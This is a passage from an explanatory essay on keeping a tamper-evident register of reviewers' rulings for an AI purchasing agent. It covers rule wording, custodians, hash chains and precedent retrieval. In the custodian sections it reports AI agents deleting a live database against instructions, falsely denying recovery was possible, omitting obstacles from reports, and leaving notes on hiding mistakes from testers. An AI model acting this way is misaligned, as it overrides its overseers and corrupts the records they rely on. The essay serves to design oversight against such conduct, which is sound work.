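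Andrikopoulos suggests generalising a correction until it would prevent at least two different future errors, and stopping "before platitude". A one-off error needs no rule. This advice comes from one engineer's practice and has no measurements behind it, but the telephone ruling could go wrong in either of the ways it warns against, by being too narrow or too general.

Suppose that in the agent's sixteenth month a different supplier, Harrow Tools, sends a letter through the company's supplier website, giving a new bank account and a new telephone number. The agent asks the sixth reviewer for permission to update the record and pay an invoice for $3,900. It adds that a colleague has rung the number on the letter, and that the person who answered confirmed the change. The outcome depends on how the second reviewer worded the ruling:

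| Version | Wording | Result for Harrow Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Don't pay Calder Pumps' invoice 2207 into the new account until someone has telephoned them. | This is another supplier and another invoice, so the ruling doesn't apply and nothing holds up the payment. |
| Too broad | Check supplier information before acting on it. | A colleague has checked, so the payment goes ahead. |
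| Usable | Before we pay a supplier into an account we have not used for them before, a member of the finance staff confirms it by ringing a number we held before the request arrived. This applies to any amount, however the request reaches us. If we hold no such number, the head of finance decides. | The call went to a number that came with the request, so it doesn't count. The payment waits until someone rings the old number. |

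If the letter is a forgery, the forger answered the phone, and the money would go out under either faulty version of the ruling. The broad version can also lead to too many calls, because a conscientious reviewer might take it to require one about every delivery date and price. Colleagues would soon learn to ignore the ruling.

The usable version also corrects a flaw in the original ruling, which required a call but did not specify which number to call. Andrikopoulos recommends checking any new rule for circumstances in which it would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The telephone rule does so when the fraudster supplies the number, because the call then reassures everyone that the account is genuine.

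The agent will also read the rule, and permissions may need even plainer wording than prohibitions. In a separate part of Pochampally's study, models were given a standing policy and a task, and had to choose between acting and asking. They chose correctly 99.7% of the time when the policy required them to ask, but only 73.5% of the time when it allowed them to act. The gap did not appear in every type of task. Where it does appear, the agent asks reviewers about actions that a standing approval already covers.

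### An experiment with rules written in advance

The usable version benefits from hindsight, since its author knows about the forged email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested rules that people wrote before any case arose. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

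One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule allowed the assistant to act automatically, required it to ask first, or prohibited the action. Actions outside the four kinds ran automatically.

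People who wrote rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. After statistical adjustment, rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less than those who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Their gap with the model-assisted group was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Later recruits all joined the rule-writing group, which weakens the randomisation, but the main gap was slightly larger among earlier recruits, at 25 points. Rule-writers faced fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was included.

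Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group ran automatically under a permissive rule. Participants had personally approved the other 133. They had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, rule-writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who judged every action. Setting a rule may have made people less wary, but the experiment cannot establish this because rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them.

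Rules that settled the matter in advance performed better, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered (67%). This rate is slightly higher than when people judged each case. The comparison is only suggestive, because cautious people may have been more likely to choose "never". The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

A standing rule in a decision register has to state the answer, or at least what must happen before the answer can be yes. "Ask the reviewer" is barely a ruling. If the second reviewer had written "check with finance before changing bank details", the sixth reviewer would have had to decide the Harrow Tools request from scratch, and might have wrongly believed that a safeguard was in place.

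The experiment also gives some support for waiting until there are cases to learn from. Every request to read private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate request. But 23 of the 35 participants, who could not know what requests would come, chose "ask first". Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in a person's decisions and propose a narrower rule for that person to confirm. For example, after several approvals of messages to one recipient, it might propose allowing messages to that recipient while still asking about new recipients.

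Nobody has tested whether rules derived from cases in this way work better for successive reviewers. Yan's participants wrote rules for four broad categories and applied them to their own decisions within minutes, with no real money or data at risk. In a register, whoever writes a rule knows the details of an actual case, which should make it easier to be specific, but the person who applies the rule months later was not involved in that case. The closest evidence is a simulation by Brigham and colleagues, cited by Yan, of an assistant that turns one permission decision into a broader rule. In the simulation, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

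A company could find out by adapting the blind repeat test. Some reviewers would turn old rulings into standing rules, and others would decide later requests. Half of this second group would have the rule, and half would have only the record of the original case. The company would need to count the legitimate requests each half refused as well as the harmful ones it let through, because a rule as blunt as "never change a supplier's bank details" would let no harmful changes through but would also block legitimate ones.

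## Deciding who keeps the record of rulings

The telephone rule protects the company only while its wording stays intact. If someone shortens "ringing a number we held before the request arrived" to "ringing the supplier", the Harrow Tools payment goes through. The custodian of a decision register is whoever can add, change or delete entries. Many agents already have this role for their own instructions, though nobody chose them for it. The OpenClaw agent, for example, wrote Summer Yue's rule into its own memory file.

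Several parties usually write to an agent's memory. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM Research, lists the agent itself, its users, other agents, and the organisation that publishes rules and policies. A storage system will hold all their entries, but it doesn't determine whose entry prevails, who must approve a change, or who may delete an entry.

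### The agent as custodian

Having the purchasing agent keep the record would have several advantages. It was running when each of its six reviewers made their rulings, and nobody else has seen them all. It can draft an entry in seconds, which matters because busy teams tend to stop keeping records. It can also search 18 months of rulings while the reviewer is still reading the request.

An agent also sees details that an administrator would miss. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, after a painful failure, a team's coding agent learns that nobody should ever copy one service's test settings to the live system. A memory service run by a cloud provider would be easier to administer, but it might never have extracted that lesson from the agent's work. The drawback is that if the lesson sits in one developer's tool, colleagues can't review or correct it, and it disappears when the developer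 changes tools.

The main objection to having the agent keep the register is that reviewers use it to judge the agent. The agent can leave out a refusal, reword a condition so that it permits more, or return only approvals in response to a search. Any of this can happen by mistake, just as routine summaries lose instructions. A later section covers agents that cite only the favourable rulings in a request.

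### How accurately agents report their own work

No published experiment appears to have had an agent keep the record of the rulings that bind it. The closest evidence comes from agents' reports on their own work, where the agent also describes something that affects how people judge it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run unauthorised commands and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had also said all versions of the database were gone. He then found that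 the rollback did work. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that 1,206 executives' records were lost and that the agent made up 4,000 user records to cover the damage, but this account is second-hand and the motive is hard to establish.

Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated, meaning it made a false statement without any basis. The company then had the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. Error is a plausible explanation, since the agent had already admitted deleting the data and had little to gain by denying that it was recoverable. But Lemkin could not tell from the conversation that the admission was true and the statement about the rollback was false, and found out only by trying the rollback. A reviewer who asks the purchasing agent whether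 anyone has ruled on bank details before can't check the answer this way without a second record.

More recent models still have trouble with such reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on two models released that November, has a section on "blocker deception". According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI said in its launch announcement that this happened in two tests, and gave a missing file as an example of an obstacle. It added that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

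The same announcement said that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Their conduct had improved while one aspect of their reporting got worse, so a company can't assume that a well-behaved agent keeps complete records. A refusal is an obstacle to an agent trying to pay a supplier, so an agent that tends to leave obstacles out of its reports may also leave refusals out of a register.

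Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because in some tests it had not accurately disclosed what it had done and had gone beyond its authorised tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to misusing a record. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that during training it many times added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers.

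These findings show that omission and concealment both occur in capable models, so an agent's unchecked account is a poor basis for a register. They don't establish how often a deployed agent would corrupt one, because developers look for bad behaviour in their tests and the GPT-5.6 Sol instances come from training.

### Two models of erasable records

Harry Pei, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied what happens to good behaviour when people can edit their own records. His main example is online reviews, where a seller may pay or threaten a customer to remove a bad review. The work is game theory, so its results depend on its assumptions, and it includes no data on AI agents.

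The first model, in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023), has one long-lived player who meets a new short-lived player in each period, much as an agent meets successive reviewers. The long-lived player is either honest, always behaving well and never erasing anything, or opportunistic, behaving well or badly depending on which benefits it more. An opportunist can erase its latest action, which lowers its payoff less than behaving well does. Each newcomer sees the actions that remain, but not how many are missing or how long the long-lived player has been around.

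If the purchasing agent were the long-lived player, the argument would run as follows:

1. An opportunistic agent can always break a ruling and erase the entry. The next reviewer then sees the same record as the last one did, so the agent's standing doesn't fall.
2. The agent will therefore follow a ruling only if one more good entry raises its standing by enough to repay the effort. Standing has a ceiling, so these increases can't go on forever. After some number of good entries, the record must count as complete proof of honesty, and an opportunist has no reason to build a longer one.
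3. A reviewer who sees a short, clean record can't tell a new honest agent from an old opportunist that has erased a lot. The longer agents stay in service, the more old opportunists there are, and the longer a record must be before it convinces anyone.
4. With a long enough service life, the length needed to convince reviewers exceeds the length that an opportunist would be willing to build. The only consistent outcome is that some opportunists misbehave openly at the start, which makes the remaining clean records more credible. They will do this only if they lose nothing by it, so building a reputation must be worth almost no more than being distrusted from the beginning.

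In this model, a long clean record eventually earns a lot of trust, but a patient and sufficiently long-lived opportunist gives up nearly as much to build the record as it gains from it. Pei finds that this happens even if only a small fraction of players are opportunists. The newcomers lose very little, because they respond to the risk by withholding trust. A promise to behave well and never erase anything is also worth much less if the newcomers have any doubt about it. For the company, this would mean that an agent that follows every ruling may be unable to prove it, and reviewers would keep checking work they could safely leave to it.

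In the second model, from *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025), all players are potentially long-lived. Large numbers of them meet in random pairs and play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The only thing each player sees about the partner's past is the partner's record, after any editing. If players can erase entries, those with sufficiently long lives almost never cooperate.

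For example, suppose that a player's expected average is between 0 and 3 points per period, depending on its record, that defecting always brings 1 point more than cooperating, and that a point in the next period is worth 99% of a point now. A player who can erase entries can always show the same record again, so the value of its record never falls. The player gives up 1 point each time it cooperates, so it will cooperate only if doing so raises its expected average by about 0.01 points per period, a permanent gain worth about 1 point today. The average can rise by only 3 points in total, so the player will cooperate at most about 300 times. That is up to 30% of a life of 1,000 periods, but only 1% of a life of 30,000.

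Adding entries has a similar effect, for the opposite reason. A player who can add good entries at will could show today any record it might show later, so the value of its record can't rise over time. The player will then cooperate only if defecting would lower that value. If monitoring is noisy, even players who cooperate sometimes get bad entries, so their records lose value too, and after a limited number of periods they have too little left to lose. The argument fails if monitoring is perfect. Pei gives an example of full cooperation in which players can add entries but not remove them, and each cooperates as long as neither record contains a defection.

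The result applies to players with very long lives. Players with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. For lifespans in between, some cooperation is possible if monitoring is precise enough and the payoffs have the right form. For instance, when players can erase entries, they must gain more by defecting against a partner who cooperates than against one who defects.

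### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent is self-interested. Both models require a player that weighs the future value of its record against what it gives up by behaving well today, and nobody has shown that a purchasing agent does this over thousands of decisions. The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for its successors are some evidence of a system acting to benefit a later version of itself, but they come only from training. The assumption may fit the agent's supplier better, since the supplier has contracts to renew and would benefit from a clean record.

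The third step of the first model's argument holds even without self-interest, because it depends only on reviewers knowing that entries can disappear. If routine summaries accidentally omit refusals, a record full of approvals is still weak evidence that the agent has behaved well, because a record that had lost many refusals would look the same.

Random matching doesn't fit, since the purchasing agent deals with one finance department, whose members can talk to one another. The first model is therefore the better guide, although Pei's newcomers have only the record, while the sixth reviewer could telephone the fifth or look at the bank's payment records. Real reviewers may also be less suspicious than the players in the model. If it doesn't occur to them that entries might be missing, they will reward a clean record, and the agent will benefit from erasing refusals.

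The assumption about age is the easiest for a company to remove. Pei notes that if the long-lived player can't erase anything, the length of its record reveals its age. Conversely, a reviewer who knows how many entries there should be can tell how many are missing. The agent's installation date gives only a rough estimate, because the number of rulings varies widely from month to month, but numbering every entry gives the exact count. The models also assume that erasing is easy, which the company can change by denying the agent permission to delete entries.

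### The surveillance court and its dependence on the government

Human institutions have faced the same problem. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises certain kinds of surveillance in secret, usually after hearing only from the government. In May 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect bulk telephone records showing which numbers were in contact and when. The government had to seek renewal about every 90 days, and the court's judges take turns on duty, so different judges ruled on the same long-running programme.

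The court allowed the agency to search the records only for numbers that it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department notified the court that the agency had been comparing newly arrived records each day with an "alert list" of numbers, most of which had never met that standard. According to the court's orders from that year, which the government declassified in 2013, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had been through the required check. The government had wrongly told the court in its reports that all of them were approved.

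In an order of 2 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the programme's safeguards "has never functioned effectively". The breaches had occurred daily for more than two years. The agency said it had taken the condition to apply only to stored records, an interpretation Walton found hard to believe. It also said no single person had fully understood how the system worked technically. Walton allowed collection to continue but required the court's approval for each search, except where there was an imminent threat to life. A wider review then found further breaches, and in September 2009 the court restored the agency's power to approve searches.

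The court had its own intact copies of its rulings, which stated the condition clearly, and judges renewed it repeatedly. But they had no independent account of what the agency was doing. The problem came to light through another part of the same government, not the court, after Justice Department lawyers asked questions at an agency briefing. Similarly, moving the telephone rule out of the agent's reach will not help much if the agent also supplies the only evidence that somebody made the call. That evidence should come from the telephone system or the caller.

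The parallel has limits. The agency was a large organisation with lawyers, and its programme was so secret that few outsiders could have noticed a discrepancy, whereas a finance department can look at its own bank statements. But the judges had more authority and more time per decision than most reviewers of an AI agent, and they still didn't discover the breaches themselves.

### Four possible custodians

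The agent, the platform, the review team or an outside party could keep the register of rulings. The platform means the software that the agent runs on and the company that supplies it. An outside party could be an auditor who doesn't report to the finance department.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sees every ruling it receives, and drafts and searches cheaply | The register limits what it may do, and its summaries lose conditions |
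| Platform | Logs requests and clicks automatically, whatever the agent reports | Misses rulings made elsewhere, and the supplier wants its product to look reliable |
| Review team | Knows what a ruling meant and why somebody made it | Has little time, and may want to hide its own mistakes |
| Outside party | Gains little from changing an entry | Sees only what others send it, and adds cost and delay |

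The platform is best placed to record the bare facts of a request, because its log can show the exact command and the time of the answer without relying on the agent's description. But the log is a poor guide to what the answer meant. Huang imagines an approval record with 47 green lights, one for each operation, that doesn't show the operations' combined effect. The platform may also be unable to identify who had authority. Huang cites a figure of 28% for organisations that can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person.

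A supplier that keeps the record also has an interest in what it shows. In the Replit case, the same company supplied the agent, the system it ran on and the later explanation of what went wrong. The explanation was probably right, but a customer in a dispute with a supplier shouldn't have to rely on the supplier's copy of the evidence. The customer may also lose access to a record on the platform when the contract ends.

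Reviewers have their own reasons to alter a register. If the sixth reviewer approves the Harrow Tools payment and the money disappears, that reviewer might delete the approval or reword the telephone rule to make it look slightly vaguer on that date. A register that only the agent is forbidden to edit would allow this, and would be unfair to the agent's supplier if the company later blamed the agent for the loss.

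An outside auditor has the least reason to interfere with the register, but having one transcribe every ruling would be expensive, and the register contains suppliers' bank details that the company would rather not send elsewhere. The auditor can instead keep a short code computed from the entries, which is enough to show later whether anyone has changed them.

### An append-only register, step by step

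An append-only register lets people add entries but not change or delete them. If a ruling contains a mistake, someone adds a correction that refers to it, and both stay on file. (A later section covers information the company must delete by law.) A company can prevent most alterations by withholding permission to edit, but whoever administers the system can get around the restriction. Three further steps make such changes detectable.

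The first is to have software outside the agent number each new entry in sequence, using a counter that the agent can't reset. If entry 42 is deleted, there is a gap between 41 and 43. If the latest entries are deleted, the counter is higher than the last number in the register. An agent that numbered its own entries could hide a deletion by renumbering the rest. Numbering doesn't reveal changes to an entry's wording, however, because the altered entry keeps its number.

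The second step deals with wording by using a hash, a code of fixed length that a public formula computes from a text. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 characters whether the text is a sentence or a book. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Producing another text with the same hash is impractical. Each entry in the register includes the hash of the entry before it, so that

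hₙ = H(n, textₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the formula, n is the entry's number, textₙ is its content and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. With made-up hashes shortened to four characters, part of the purchasing agent's register might look like this:

| Number | Ruling | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | The agent may correct suppliers' postal addresses. | b07d | 3f9a |
| 42 | Before we pay into a new account, finance rings a number we already held. | 3f9a | c218 |
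| 43 | Refused: second payment of invoice 2231. | c218 | 90e4 |

Suppose someone deletes the words "we already held" from entry 42. Its hash changes from c218 to, say, 5d66. Entry 43 still contains c218, so anyone who recomputes entry 42's hash will find that the two values don't match. To hide the change, the person would have to put 5d66 into entry 43, which changes that entry's hash too, and then update every later entry in the same way. Someone who controls the whole register could do this in moments with a short program, and all the hashes would match again.

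The third step is to deposit the latest hash somewhere the custodian can't write. At the end of each day, the software could send the number 43 and the hash 90e4 to the company's auditor. A forger who rebuilds the chain ends up with a different final hash, which won't match the auditor's copy. The deposit also shows whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone doesn't reveal because the remaining entries still fit together. With daily deposits, a careful forger still has up to a day to change new entries unnoticed.

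| Tampering | Numbers | Chained hashes | Deposited hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an entry from the middle | Reveal it | Reveal it | Reveals it |
| Deleting the latest entries | Reveal it if checked against the counter | Don't reveal it | Reveals it |
| Changing an entry's wording | Don't reveal it | Reveal it | Reveals it |
| Changing the wording and recomputing all later hashes | Don't reveal it | Don't reveal it | Reveals it |
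| Never entering a ruling | Don't reveal it | Don't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it |
| Giving a misleading summary of accurate entries | Don't reveal it | Don't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it |

The last column assumes that the deposit came after the affected entries and that someone compares it with the register. The checks take a computer a few seconds, but someone other than the custodian has to run them.

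The last two failures in the table are the ones an agent is most likely to cause. A ruling that nobody enters gets no number or hash, so the chain shows no gap where it should be. A ruling typed into a conversation, like the one about telephoning, could easily be lost this way. One remedy is for the register to send the reviewer a receipt for each ruling, with the entry's number and exact wording. A reviewer who doesn't get a receipt knows that the ruling is missing while they still remember it. The company can also compare the register with the platform's log of approvals and refusals, though this will not catch a ruling given by telephone.

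Hashes also preserve errors in the record. In Arslan's simulated lending office, a chain of hashes would only have kept the wrong amount in the register. Hashes don't reveal omissions in the agent's summaries either. If the agent tells the sixth reviewer that "the company confirms new accounts by telephone", the reviewer doesn't learn which number to ring, even if entry 42 is intact and every hash is correct.

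### Dividing the work

Jayaram and colleagues argue against append-only storage for agents. They say a memory that software only adds to will "rot" as it fills with duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions, which crowd out what the agent needs. In one example, an agent's search no longer finds a one-line preference ("always target Java 11") because a week of detailed activity records outnumbers it. They want the memory system to decide whether to merge, replace, set aside or reject each new item.

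The objection is sound for the notes that an agent works from, but it doesn't require anyone to edit the original rulings. Jayaram and colleagues themselves distinguish records of what happened, which should not change, from facts that need updating and procedures that need consolidating. A company can do the same by keeping a register of every ruling as the reviewer made it and a separate, shorter working guide. The guide states the rules currently in force and cites the register entry behind each one by number. People can rewrite it as often as they like because anyone can check it against the register. Jayaram and colleagues tested whether shared memory makes agents more reliable at multi-step tasks, so whether this separation would help reviewers still needs to be tested.

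With two documents, the agent can do most of the clerical work without keeping the record itself. It drafts the entry while the facts are fresh and attaches the request and the original email from the platform's log. The draft stays in a separate area until the reviewer has read it and corrected the reason, scope and conditions. IT Brew describes a similar arrangement at a cleaning company, where a second agent holds new records in a temporary store and an employee can undo a mistaken overwrite.

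Once the reviewer confirms the draft, an ordinary program adds it to the register, assigns the number and computes the hash. This step shouldn't involve a language model. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical tasks in general should be carried out by a fixed script, because it follows known steps and can record who changed what, and when. The review team decides what the entries mean but can't edit them. The auditor receives the daily hash. From time to time, the auditor also recomputes the chain and checks a few entries against bank statements and telephone records, so that the evidence of compliance doesn't come only from the agent.

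The agent can still read and search the whole register. Its answers should give entry numbers and show the original wording next to any summary, so that a reviewer can see at once if the summary omits a condition. If an entry looks wrong or out of date, the agent can draft a correction for the reviewer to approve or refuse like any other request.

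## Showing reviewers the relevant past rulings

The sixth reviewer won't read several hundred register entries while a supplier waits for payment. Software has to search the register for rulings that resemble the new request, someone has to pick out the ones that apply, and the reviewer has to use those to decide. A useful ruling can get lost at any of these steps.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the argument for guiding AI by decided cases rather than by general rules alone. A case shows in detail what a principle means in practice, and people who can't agree on a principle can often agree about a particular case. A company could avoid searching for past rulings by giving reviewers only a list of general rules, but the reviewers would then have no cases to consult.

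### Retrieval, selection and decision

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned these steps into a procedure and tested it on judgements about online posts:

1. A language model converts each past case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares the new case's list with the stored ones and retrieves the 15 closest cases.
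2. The person deciding marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. A case doesn't apply if it differs from the new one in a way that undermines the argument for the earlier decision. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent.
3. Software counts the decisions in the cases marked as precedents and adopts the most common one. The closest case breaks a tie.

In the experiment, 95 participants each judged ten cases using either retrieved cases or written guidelines. The 35 recruited through Reddit decided whether to keep or remove comments in one of three communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. The other 60 were paid online workers, who rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They were grouped by whether they had been the target of toxic posts. Chen and Zhang also ran both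 versions with an older language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in place of the people.

| Group | Gain in accuracy over guidelines, people | Gain, language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
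| Had been a target | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |

The samples were small. The r/Coronavirus result for people, which only just reached significance, comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differed because its moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguity.

Accuracy here meant agreement with the group. The right answer for a comment was whatever the community's moderators had done, and the right answer for a post was the average rating from earlier raters with the same background. So precedents helped people decide as the group would, which is what a company wants if its problem is inconsistency. But a group can agree on an unsafe decision. If the last four reviewers of the purchasing agent had all accepted a confirming email in place of a telephone call, a fifth who did the same would have paid a forger and still scored perfectly on this measure.

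The paper's abstract says retrieving more cases helped, but the detailed results are less clear. Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of shorter lists by ignoring all but the closest one, three, five or ten cases. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some groups, but in r/Games it was still improving at ten. Very short lists gave erratic results, partly because they sometimes contained no case with the right answer. Five to ten cases is a reasonable starting point for a busy reviewer, provided the search finds relevant ones.

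### Binding and advisory precedents

Those results are for binding precedents, where participants chose which cases applied but the count then decided the outcome. Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own decision after reading the cases, so the study covers advisory precedents too. In the four groups that had gained from binding precedents, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, advisory precedents gave a gain of 20 points, while binding ones gave no reliable gain.

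This is weaker support for binding force than it looks. Chen and Zhang compared each version with the guidelines, not with the other version. The test also favours binding precedents, since a count of a group's past decisions should predict well what the same group decided.

Experiments with judges also give reason to doubt that advisory precedents have much effect on decisions. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal, with a randomly assigned precedent that was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant. The precedent's effect was barely detectable. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), a weak precedent had no detectable effect on US federal judges, but legally irrelevant facts about the defendant influenced them. Their written reasons discussed the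 precedent and left out those facts. A reviewer who cites a past ruling may likewise have decided on other grounds, so a company should look at what reviewers decide as well as what they cite.

A majority count would be a poor way to make the purchasing agent's rulings binding, because five approvals of ordinary payments would override the one ruling that requires a telephone call first, even though none of them contradicts it. It would be safer to make general rules like that one binding, with a stated procedure for exceptions, and to treat approvals of individual payments as advice. When no past ruling applies, the reviewer decides the case afresh. Chen and Zhang's procedure instead adopted the closest case's decision, even if a participant thought that no retrieved case applied.

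### Combining precedents with written rules

Chen and Zhang compared cases with rules, but a reviewer can have both. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared written rules alone with the same rules plus the five most similar past decisions. It tested two models, Jev and Laya, which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. For each post, the models had to name the rule it broke or answer that it broke none.

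Adding precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12 percentage points in six large Reddit communities, 5 points across a wider set of communities, and 22 points on Facebook's hate-speech policy. On the same three tests, Laya's accuracy fell by 1 point, rose by 1 and rose by 9. Both models received the same material, so the benefit depends heavily on who or what reads the precedents.

In the wider set of communities, when Mazzoni and Failla limited Jev's choices to the rules that had come up in the retrieved cases, its accuracy rose from 54% to 58% because it cleared more of the harmless comments. But it named the right rule for only 29% of the comments that broke one, down from 44%. That would be a bad trade in payments, where one missed forgery can cost more than many unnecessary calls. The reviewer's screen should therefore always show the binding rules, even when the search doesn't connect them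 with the request.

### A search that misses the telephone ruling

Harrow Tools' letter, with its new bank account, shows how a search can fail even when everything it returns is accurate. Suppose the agent words its request like this: "Harrow Tools has issued revised remittance details. Update the record and release $3,900 for drill bits and cutting discs." Remittance details are instructions for where to send payment. The software returns the five closest entries (with invented similarity scores):

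| Rank | Past ruling | Similarity | Type of action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved: Harrow Tools, drill bits, $3,600 | 0.86 | Payment to a known account | Invoice matches order |
| 2 | Approved: Harrow Tools, cutting discs, $4,150 | 0.84 | Payment to a known account | Invoice matches order |
| 3 | Approved: Brandt Supplies, drill bits, $3,850 | 0.81 | Payment to a known account | Invoice matches order |
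| 4 | Approved: Harrow Tools, saw blades, $2,900 | 0.80 | Payment to a known account | Invoice matches order |
| 5 | Approved: Brandt Supplies, cutting discs, $4,400 | 0.78 | Payment to a known account | Invoice matches order |
| 14 | Before we pay into a new account, finance rings a number we already held. | 0.52 | Payment to a new account | Someone may be impersonating a supplier |

The reviewer sees five approvals of almost identical purchases but not the telephone rule. A search for matching words would miss the rule because the request contains "remittance details" and the rule contains "account". An embedding search handles synonyms better, but most of this request is about tools, which the rule doesn't mention. Retrieving 15 entries would have included the rule, but below 13 others that the reviewer had no reason to read.

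An index by type of action solves this. Before the search, the payment software compares the account number in the request with the accounts the company has already used for Harrow Tools. It finds no match, so it labels the request "payment to a new account" and puts every current ruling with that label at the top of the list. The label has to come from the payment data, because the agent could honestly describe the request as "update a supplier record", which would bring up the wrong rulings.

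An index by reason can catch a forger who changes the supplier's telephone number before asking for a payment change. Suppose the first letter gives only a new telephone number for Harrow Tools, and a second letter a month later gives the new account. Finance would follow the telephone rule, ring the number on file, and reach the forger. The action index doesn't help with the first letter, because changing a telephone number isn't a payment. But the review team can keep a short list of the kinds of request that raise each reason, and put every change to a supplier's contact details under "someone may be impersonating a supplier". The telephone rule would then appear with the first letter. It doesn't strictly apply, but it gives the reviewer good reason to confirm the change by ringing the old number.

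Chen and Zhang note that legal databases have specialised indexes of this kind. They used embeddings because nobody had built such an index for the posts they studied. A finance department could build one more easily, since its systems already record suppliers, accounts and amounts. Labels can be wrong, and a new kind of fraud may fit none of them, so the similarity search is still worth running as well. A company can test the combined system by taking, for example, 50 old requests for which someone knows the governing ruling and counting how often that ruling appears on the first screen.

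The information on the first screen is likely to affect decisions. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) found that Wikipedia articles written by law students about decided cases led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of the judges' opinions.

### Superficial likeness

A past ruling can resemble the current request in every respect except the one that decided the ruling. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle such cases when deciding refunds and claims. In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game after an update removed its online co-op mode. The customer has played for three hours, but the policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion.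 The model also saw three past cases with the same complaint, each with a separate problem, such as a ban from the game or a purchase 200 days old.

When the records showed that the company had refused those three refunds, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the new one in all six attempts. When Yao and colleagues changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved all six and cited "similar past cases" in one of its explanations. Across 65 borderline requests under nine public policies, the same change raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points. In a separate run, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A similarity search looks for near-copies, so it tends to find the cases that influence the model most, whether or not they should.

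Past cases can influence new decisions even when reviewers don't see how those cases were decided. With the old decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often when shown cases whose facts supported approval than when shown cases whose facts supported refusal. A borderline request may look weak next to one that clearly deserves approval. The shift was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved, so it wasn't just a correction of over-generous decisions.

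These subjects were AI models, and people may behave differently (the judges in Spamann's study hardly responded to precedent). The results apply most directly if a company has a model read the past rulings and recommend an answer to the reviewer.

### One mistake copied many times

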